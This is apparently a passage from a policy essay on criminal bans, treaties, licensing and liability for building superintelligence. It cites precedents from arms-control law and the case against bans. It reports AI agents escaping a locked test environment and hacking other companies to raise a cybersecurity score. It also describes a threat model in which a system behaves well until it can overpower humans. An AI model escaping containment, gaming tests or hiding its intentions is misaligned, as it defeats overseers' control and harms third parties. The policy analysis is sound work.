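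Of the three, only postericide really fits a developer who hopes for a good outcome and accepts a risk of extinction. But the prosecution would still have to prove recklessness, which McKinnon defines as imposing an impermissible danger while being conscious that it is impermissible. The first part might be easy to prove, given the executives' own warnings. Häggström notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. But Häggström also thinks some companies believe humanity will be safer if they build superintelligence before their rivals do. An executive who believed that would say the danger was permissible because the alternative was worse.

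A court would therefore have to decide how much risk is too much. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, given the other dangers AI might help people escape. Häggström replies that such a limit cannot sensibly apply to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases. If courts judged each developer only on its own model, they could acquit every developer even as the total risk became intolerable.

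Adding any of these crimes to the Rome Statute would require a two-thirds majority of the member states. The change would then apply only to members that accepted it, and so not to the United States or China, which are not members.

### The treaty route

A treaty could ban building superintelligence without relying on an international court. Each member state would make breaches a crime under its own law and prosecute offenders in its own courts. The treaty could also oblige members to prosecute suspects found on their territory or extradite them, as the UN Convention against Torture does, so that a developer could not escape prosecution by moving between member states. In the United States, ratification would normally require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

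In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is narrower than the American bill's performance test and harder to satisfy than the British draft's test of overcoming one country's security forces. Nobody could safely check whether a system met this definition.

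The draft does not require proof that a developer intended to build superintelligence. It treats any unauthorised development that breaks its training limits as aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer says. This is sensible between governments, because inspectors can measure a training run more easily than they can establish a motive. It would be much more troubling in a criminal court. A company that trained a large weather model without permission could be punished for trying to build superintelligence, even if it only wanted better forecasts. National legislators could solve this by making the unauthorised run a separate offence with a lower penalty, and requiring proof of intent for the more serious charge.

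The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could not use more than 10^23 operations to retrain existing models. The treaty body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, so the weather company might get permission if it asked.

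To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to go into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of these chips could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about a week. A run of 10^24 would take the same chips about two years, so a developer using an unmonitored cluster below the size limit would be very slow to break the training limit.

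Better algorithms would gradually undo this. By one estimate, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient general-purpose training and better AI chips, and forbids its members to fund, teach or publish research that the treaty body prohibits. The paper says that restricting research is normally a bad idea but is necessary here. A professor could become an offender by publishing a faster training method, even without using a large computer.

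Criminal law would come in through Article IX, which would require each country to impose penalties strong enough to deter prohibited research, and to change its statutes if necessary. The article does not specify prison, though the commentary says the penalties may need to be severe and mentions the prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act. Enforcement may be more practical than it sounds, because the authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

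Checking on the governments would be harder. The draft allows inspections of suspected secret sites at 24 hours' notice, but only if the treaty's executive council agrees unanimously. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. Members would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers, and the draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities, including those in countries that had never signed. The draft justifies this as self-defence, but many international lawyers would reject that justification for attacking a laboratory that had not been used to attack anyone.

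Part of the design may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because the AI systems of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that once systems could do so, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be more intrusive. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI systems are close to that point or past it.

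### Red lines and the Manchester Compact

Governments are discussing much less than a ban on superintelligence. More than 200 prominent people supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a request launched at the United Nations in September 2025 for governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval. Limits on particular behaviour like this would be easier to turn into offences than a ban on superintelligence, but a company could respect all of them and still build a superintelligence. Governments have not agreed on such limits, and the deadline is less than a month away.

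On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These subjects do not include a ban on superintelligence or criminal penalties. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter (December 2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. ControlAI wants a national law first, leading to a treaty.

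The compact could still help prosecutors later. Companies that had to disclose risks would find it harder to plead ignorance, and independent checks might produce measurements precise enough to use in a criminal statute.

### What earlier bans suggest

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best model for combining a treaty with criminal law. Article VII requires each member to make the activities the convention forbids a crime, including when its citizens carry them out abroad. In Britain, a person who makes a chemical weapon can be imprisoned for life.

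Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies water but was also a weapon in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore covers all toxic chemicals except those held for permitted purposes and in suitable quantities, and it lists particular chemicals for inspectors to check. A law on superintelligence could copy the lists more easily than the test of purpose, which would not separate safe AI developers from dangerous ones because both usually have peaceful purposes.

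A broad definition can also cover people it was not meant to cover. American prosecutors used their chemical weapons law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover. The lover suffered a minor burn to her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a case. Members have mostly complied with the ban. They had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

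The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar test of peaceful purpose, and many countries punish breaches with long prison terms. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which suggests that criminal laws do little when the state itself is the offender.

Nuclear weapons are easier to define and detect than superintelligence, since making one requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Countries can have nuclear power if they accept inspections, and Scher and colleagues would treat AI chips in much the same way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, North Korea left, and all four built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that an agreement on superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure.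 That view may be too pessimistic, because a ban that failed after 20 years would still give researchers 20 more years to work on safety.

Human cloning is the closest precedent for banning something before anyone has done it. A cloned child can be defined exactly as a person genetically identical to another. Britain punishes reproductive cloning with up to ten years in prison. France classes it as a crime against the human species, punishable by up to 30 years in prison, in the same part of its penal code as crimes against humanity. French legislators did not need the Rome Statute to condemn a technology in terms close to "crimes against humanity".

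No one has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, but the bans may not be the main reason. Cloning would be dangerous for the child, and few people want it. Scientists mainly wanted cloned embryos for medical research, and countries could not agree on whether to ban that too. Some, including the United States, wanted to ban it, while others wanted to ban only the birth of cloned children. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. Negotiators on superintelligence would face the same argument over whether to ban its precursors, with far more money at stake.

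## Licensing, liability and deterrence as alternatives, and the case against any ban

Several heads of leading AI companies want governments to control the most powerful systems through licensing rather than criminal punishment. Developers would need official permission to train or release such a system, and the authorities could refuse or withdraw that permission.

### What the laboratory leaders want

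On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Six days later he and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They proposed that an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power and leave smaller projects alone. They opposed trying to stop superintelligence altogether. They thought stopping it would take something like global surveillance and might still fail. Two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

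Altman has since returned partway to his earlier position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans that three laboratory heads published that summer. Altman proposes an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block the release of models from the agency's first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would start with voluntary reviews by a standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees. Elon Musk trusted officials least. He wanted companies to check one another's models and the government to step in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

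On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman and Musk backed him the same day (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). The plan would put outside evaluators with employee-level access inside the laboratories, coordinate companies in democratic countries, and eventually lead to a global agreement that includes China (Grech 2026, *Dario Is Right*). President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast" under his plan, so a company could follow it and still build a superintelligence.

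Experts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

### Where licensing fails

Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation. Large companies can afford the lawyers and technical staff that certification requires, but a start-up may not be able to. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* also warns that officials might refuse a licence to a chatbot whose opinions they disliked, such as one from the conservative search engine TUSK. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has replied that Silicon Valley libertarians see all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere see it as a restraint on corporate power, and that both views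 oversimplify. A high threshold would exempt most start-ups, but it would not prevent an agency from growing too close to the few companies it still regulated.

The stage at which a company needs a licence matters more. A licence to release a model does not control what happens while the company is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An agency that only approved releases would have had no reason to intervene before the break-in.

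A licensing system also needs a penalty for people who work without a licence. S. 2938, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would have imposed a fine of at least $1 million a day on anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying with the bill's evaluation rules. For a company worth $1 trillion, a year of fines at that minimum is less than 0.04% of its value. Many American states make it a crime to practise medicine without a licence, and a legislature could do the same for training a large model. The prosecutor would then have to prove only that the developer lacked a licence and knew it needed one. Nobody would have to decide whether the machine is superintelligent, which avoids most of the vagueness objection.

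Licensing and criminal law can therefore work together, and the American bill uses both. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its final approval before public deployment. They would also need a federal charter, which could not authorise a superintelligence. Greg Casar defends compulsory approval by arguing that no other industry sets its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk.

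The United States already has a crude version of licensing. In the summer of 2026 the White House intervened to restrict or delay models from Anthropic and then OpenAI over fears of cyberattacks. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific authority to block a model and no fixed thresholds for doing so. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called it "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Under a statute, companies would at least know what they had to do and could appeal.

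### Making developers pay

Under liability law, developers don't need permission to build, but they or their insurers pay when someone is hurt. Victims who sue for negligence must usually show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when experts disagree about what counts as reasonable care with a frontier model.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes something stricter in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would treat training and deploying the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite, so developers would pay for the harm they caused however careful they had been. Developers would also have to carry insurance. An insurer that might lose billions has good reason to inspect laboratories and charge reckless ones more.

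Some harms are too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 billion, so society would want the developer to spend up to that amount on removing the danger. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that, and the other $90 billion of expected loss falls on everyone else. Insurance narrows the gap, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion.

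Weil would close the gap with punitive damages in cases where the harm was smaller. Courts normally use these damages to punish malice, but Weil would use them to charge the developer for the catastrophe that could have happened. Suppose the same project also has a 50% chance of a smaller accident that does $2 billion in damage. If a court would add $180 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer faces another $90 billion in expected liability when it decides whether to start, which makes its incentives roughly right.

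The scheme works only if smaller accidents are fairly likely. If the chance of one were 5%, the court would have to award $1.8 trillion, which the developer does not have. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the award in this example is 90 times the compensation.

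Weil argues that courts would award punitive damages after accidents that people survive, in reply to critics who object that no court can act after an extinction. OpenAI's July breach is a plausible example. The companies that were broken into could sue for the cost of the intrusion, and a court using Weil's method would add punitive damages for the larger danger that the breach revealed. But many campaigners expect a dangerous system to behave well until it is strong enough to overpower humans. If they are right, there would be no smaller accident to sue over.

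Extinction is also very hard to price. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of at least $800 trillion, more than all the household wealth in the world. A court that charged developers the full amount would bankrupt them, which would have much the same effect as a ban.

Some legislators would instead limit developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

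### The fight over perjury in California

California's SB 1047 suggests that even a narrow criminal penalty can dominate a debate. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. A senior officer of each company would have to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

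Perjury in California means wilfully stating something important that one knows to be false, and the maximum sentence is four years. The clause would therefore have punished an executive who lied to the state about safety. But Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, organised a letter warning that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their models. Wiener replied that this was false because an honest mistake is not perjury, and he was right about the text. The warning still spread, perhaps because founders found the mention of jail easier to remember than the legal definition.

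In August 2024 Wiener replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties, which left the bill with no criminal penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it the next month, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but they don't need permission to train or release anything. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the Act has no prison sentences. These penalties are enough to embarrass a large company but not to change its plans. The September 2026 bills would allow prison sentences, so their opponents will probably repeat the warning about jail, this time accurately.

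### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction would rely on states deterring each other instead of on courts. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argue that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI. If one made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, the others could sabotage the project with spies, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles, and this threat should deter them all from trying. The main weakness is that states may not know when to act. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a training run looks much the same from outside whether or not the model has become dangerous. A government might wait too long for proof, or guess wrongly and start a war by attacking an ordinary data centre.

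### Lives lost to delay

Opponents of any ban say that delay also leads to deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, are "a form of murder". This is legally wrong, since failing to invent a cure is not a killing. The moral claim still deserves an answer, because people do die of diseases that a later treatment would have cured, as Amodei's father did.

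Supporters of a ban can answer with Andreessen's own method of counting lives. About 60 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean about 60 million deaths, while extinction would mean about 8 billion. The delay would save lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, and many AI researchers put the total risk far higher. Amodei wants to slow down even though he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

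The same calculation makes long bans harder to justify. The 20-year delay that ControlAI has proposed would have to cut the risk by about 15 percentage points, and a permanent ban would be harder still to justify unless the danger stayed very high. Advocates would reply that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and that ordinary AI can find many of the cures. Casar has said that his bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. But the pause would stop work on the large general-purpose models that Amodei expects to help find them.

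### Concentrated power

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that fear of superintelligence serves the largest companies. In 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would eliminate open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and leave a few companies in control of the technology. He also thought it premature to regulate machines that nobody yet knew how to build. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case in July 2026. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) describes him presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments.

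This objection is stronger against licensing than against a ban, because a licence lets the approved companies continue, while a ban would stop Anthropic and OpenAI as well as everyone else. Advocates of a ban can also reply that Zuckerberg assumes people could direct a superintelligence, which is the point in dispute. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes him as wanting to "give every person the ability to direct it". Campaigners fear a machine that nobody can direct, and distributing it widely wouldn't solve that problem.

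Open-source developers would still have reason to worry. The American bill would punish possession of a banned system, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Inspectors would also need wide powers over private computers and data centres, so a ban could transfer much of the companies' power to the state.

### China and speculative risks

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed the bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, called the ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical, scientific and economic benefits because of dangers he said remained largely speculative (ITIF, 2026). He wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside development. He also argued that China would not stop just because the United States had, so a ban would give Beijing a decisive lead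 without removing the danger.

The July breach weakens the objection that the danger is speculative, because AI agents actually defeated their developer's controls. The breach fell far short of extinction, but advocates of a ban would say that a legislature waiting for firmer evidence of an irreversible disaster will get it too late to prevent one.

Their strongest reply on China is that a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it cannot control. The American lead also gives the United States some time to negotiate. Trump told the United Nations in September that the country was ahead of China "by a lot", and Sanders urged him to seek limits with President Xi Jinping. The bill would require the new department and the State Department to pursue international agreements, but the pause at home would start even without an agreement. Castro's objection to the bill as introduced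 is therefore a strong one. Sanders and Casar could have answered it by making the pause depend on a similar one in China.

Such a deal looks distant. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

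### Present harms

Some scholars of AI ethics reject the campaign for a different reason. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the 2023 letter asking for a pause by arguing that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and filling the internet with synthetic media. They wanted rules that make companies disclose how they build their systems and answer for the results.

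There is some evidence against the claim about distraction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make them less concerned about its immediate harms. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and legislators' time is scarcer than public concern. Sanders, at least, has also addressed present issues. According to Gizmodo, he has called for a moratorium on new data centres and a fund, financed by the largest AI companies, that would pay every American taxpayer $1,000 a year.

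### The split among people who accept the risk

People who take the danger seriously also disagree about bans. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can, held a debate on pausing AI. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would probably backfire because it would deprive safety researchers of new capable models to study. She added that chips would keep improving in the meantime, so capabilities might leap when the pause ended, and that development could move to less careful countries. Matthew Barnett worried about a pause with no end date because he thought enforcing it would require ever more intrusive global surveillance.

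Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause, wanted campaigners to take the case directly to the public. David Manheim supported a moratorium that governments would build up through international institutions. Scott Alexander, summarising the debate, also described a "surgical pause", which would save the delay for just before AI became dangerous, when safety research would be most useful.

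Belrose's point about research has weakened since then, because the models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 and safety researchers could study them for years without anyone training a successor. Her point about chips is harder to answer. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict chip research and algorithms as well as training. Those restrictions deal with the leap in capabilities but require much of the surveillance Barnett feared.

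The surgical pause now has support inside the industry. Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated way to pause, and in July more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories asked the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control. Advocates of a ban reply that nobody will recognise the last safe moment, and that a company in a race will always think one more step is safe. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had taken no "meaningful steps" to slow down, even though systems from all three companies had by then broken out and hacked other people's computers.
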